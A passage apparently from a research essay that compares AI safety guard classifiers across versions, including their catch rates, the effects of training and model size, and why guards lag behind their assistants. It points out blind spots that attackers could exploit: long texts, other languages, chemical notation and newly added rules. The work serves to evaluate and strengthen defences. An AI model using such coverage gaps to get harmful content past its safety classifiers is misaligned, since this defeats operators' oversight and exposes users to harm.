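| Unsafe passages caught in 256 words | 66.1 | 55.5 |
| Unsafe passages caught in 32,768 words | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| Images alone (average F1) | 47.0 | 66.0 |
| Pictures with messages (average F1) | 41.0 | 50.3 |

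The last two rows use Llama Guard 3 Vision, a separate version for images. The newer guard is better with images but worse with long texts and Arabic. Its apparent large gain in Tamil probably comes from flagging more Tamil text in general.

The average gain on images comes entirely from the tests for weapons and violence, where the older guard had almost completely failed. On the other four image tests, both guards average 66. Meta seems to have fixed two failures without making the guard better at recognizing unsafe images in general. This is closer to what the training view predicts.

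NVIDIA's guards, by contrast, got better on short texts, which most benchmarks use, and worse on long ones. In the shortest texts, the third version caught 78% of the unsafe passages, compared with 64% for the second. In the longest, it caught 17%, compared with 25%. The drop from the shortest texts to the longest therefore grew from 39 percentage points to 61. Part of the newer guard's drop is due to a formatting failure like WildGuard's, because 36% of the third version's outputs on the longest texts were not usable verdicts.

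The best available guards have improved more clearly than either of these product lines. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard score highest on RabakBench, although the test's settings favoured both, and gpt-oss-safeguard also held up best on long texts. An operator whose guard has coverage gaps may gain more by switching suppliers than by waiting for an upgrade.

A change in settings can also look like an improvement between model generations. Bai and colleagues ran the same Qwen3Guard model twice, first counting its "controversial" rating as safe and then as unsafe. On RTP-LX, the multilingual toxicity test, the share of unsafe prompts caught rose from 35% to 83%. The published accuracy and precision imply that the false-alarm rate also rose, from about 3% to 29%. Comparing an old guard model with a new one therefore requires both error rates for each, or at least catch rates measured at the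 same false-alarm rate.

### Base model, training data and size

A new generation of classifiers usually differs from the last in base model, training data and size, so its scores don't show how much each change contributed. The SingGuard results, given as average F1, come closer to separating these effects because Bai and colleagues also tested general Qwen3-VL models without guard training.

| Model | Images alone | Pictures with messages |
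|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| SingGuard 2B, before learning from the 8B version | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| SingGuard 2B, final | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| SingGuard 8B | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The 8B SingGuard, which was trained as a guard, scores 19 points higher than the general model of the same size on images and 26 points higher on pictures with messages. Making the general model about 30 times larger adds only 8 points on images and 17 on pictures with messages. The smallest SingGuard has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the largest general model but scores higher. These comparisons overstate the benefit of safety training, since SingGuard's training data resembled many of the test images. But the differences are large enough that training probably matters more than size here.

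Model size still had some effect, but distillation removed most of it. During distillation, the 2B guard model wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities the 8B model gave to each word. Before this, the 2B model was 3 points behind the 8B model on images and 6 points behind on images with messages. Afterwards, it was less than 2 points behind on both.

Model size mattered more on multilingual prompts, where the 8B guard scored 0.887 and the 2B guard 0.855, a difference of about 3 points. On the paper's ordinary text prompts, the difference was less than one point. A developer who shrinks a guard to save money may therefore lose more performance in other languages than on its main tests.

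Understanding a language didn't guarantee that a model would detect unsafe prompts in it. The largest general Qwen model caught 21% of the unsafe prompts in PolyGuard's multilingual test, but 67% of the unsafe replies in the same languages. A model that can judge Thai replies presumably understands Thai prompts too, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the low figure. SingGuard 8B caught 89% of the prompts and 88% of the replies. This is decent evidence that the difference comes from training, though better instructions might also have raised the general model's score.

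The base model's contribution is the hardest to isolate. Chen and colleagues compared six guards with their base models, looking at the attention heads that respond most to a harmful passage in a long text. The heads ranked in much the same order before and after guard training, with a correlation of at least 0.74. Training made them focus more strongly on the harmful passage, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 4. So guard training seems to strengthen abilities the base model already has rather than build new ones.

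This suggests that the two views are compatible. The base model limits what a guard can recognize, and safety training determines how reliably the guard classifies what it recognizes. Training on one form sometimes carries over to another, as it did for OmniGuard's images. This may happen only when the base model already represents the two forms in similar ways, which could be why the small Bangla classifier failed on Latin letters, though that is a guess. A cleaner test would be to train successive versions of one base model on the same safety data and measure the gaps each time, which none of these studies did.

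### Why a guard falls behind its assistant

A company can afford a large assistant because users pay for its answers. The guard adds cost and delay to every message, so operators want it small and fast. SingGuard takes 0.43 seconds per item when it gives only a verdict and 7.28 seconds when it first writes out a check of the content against each rule. Few chat services would accept a seven-second wait before every answer, so the guard they deploy usually does less reasoning than the assistant it protects.

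This makes little difference on ordinary items, since SingGuard's fast mode scored within a point of its slow mode on images. Items are harder to judge when the rules have recently changed. Bai and colleagues tested 500 items that the guard's default policy allowed but a newly added rule prohibited. The fast mode judged 54% of them correctly and the slow mode 57%, compared with 38% for the general 8B model. An operator who writes a rule against a new risk therefore can't assume that the guard will enforce it.

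Guards also lag because developers collect safety examples and retrain them only after the assistant has gained an ability and users and attackers have found uses for it. Chen and colleagues describe this happening with long text, as long prompts and long written reasoning became common while developers still trained guards almost entirely on short text.

During that delay, a gap can become more dangerous without the guard getting any worse. Suppose a classifier misses 90% of harmful requests in some notation, and the assistant answers every request that gets through and that it understands. If it understands 5% of them, an attacker's chance of success is:

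0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%

A new assistant that understands 55% raises this to:

0.90 × 0.55 = 49.5%

The increase in comprehension is realistic because it roughly equals the gap between older models and reasoning models on the SMILES string test. To bring the attacker's chance of success back to 4.5%, the operator would have to cut the classifier's miss rate from 90% to about 8%. A benchmark that tested only the classifier would not have detected the rise in the attacker's chance of success.

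One way to reduce the lag is to read the assistant's own internal states, as Anthropic does with the probe in its first screening stage. Because a probe uses these states, it should work on new languages and formats as soon as the assistant can handle them. But Google DeepMind's probes were unreliable on long prompts when trained only on short ones. If the inheritance view were sufficient, they should not have had this gap. Developers also have to refit a probe for each new assistant, because the internal states change.

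As a compromise, SingGuard's hybrid mode gives a quick verdict and goes on to check the rules only if its confidence is low. It averages 0.67 seconds and scores almost as well as the slow mode. This approach depends on the confidence estimate, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may be unreliable on unfamiliar material. Du and colleagues found that accuracy in other languages fell further than confidence did, so a guard may stop early on some of the inputs it is most likely to misjudge.

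Operators could also rerun the guard's tests in every language and format whenever they upgrade the assistant, even if the guard is unchanged. If an upgrade adds a new kind of input, such as audio or very long files, they could block it until the guard has passed its tests. They can't do this for a language the assistant already speaks, because users can start typing in it on the day of the upgrade.
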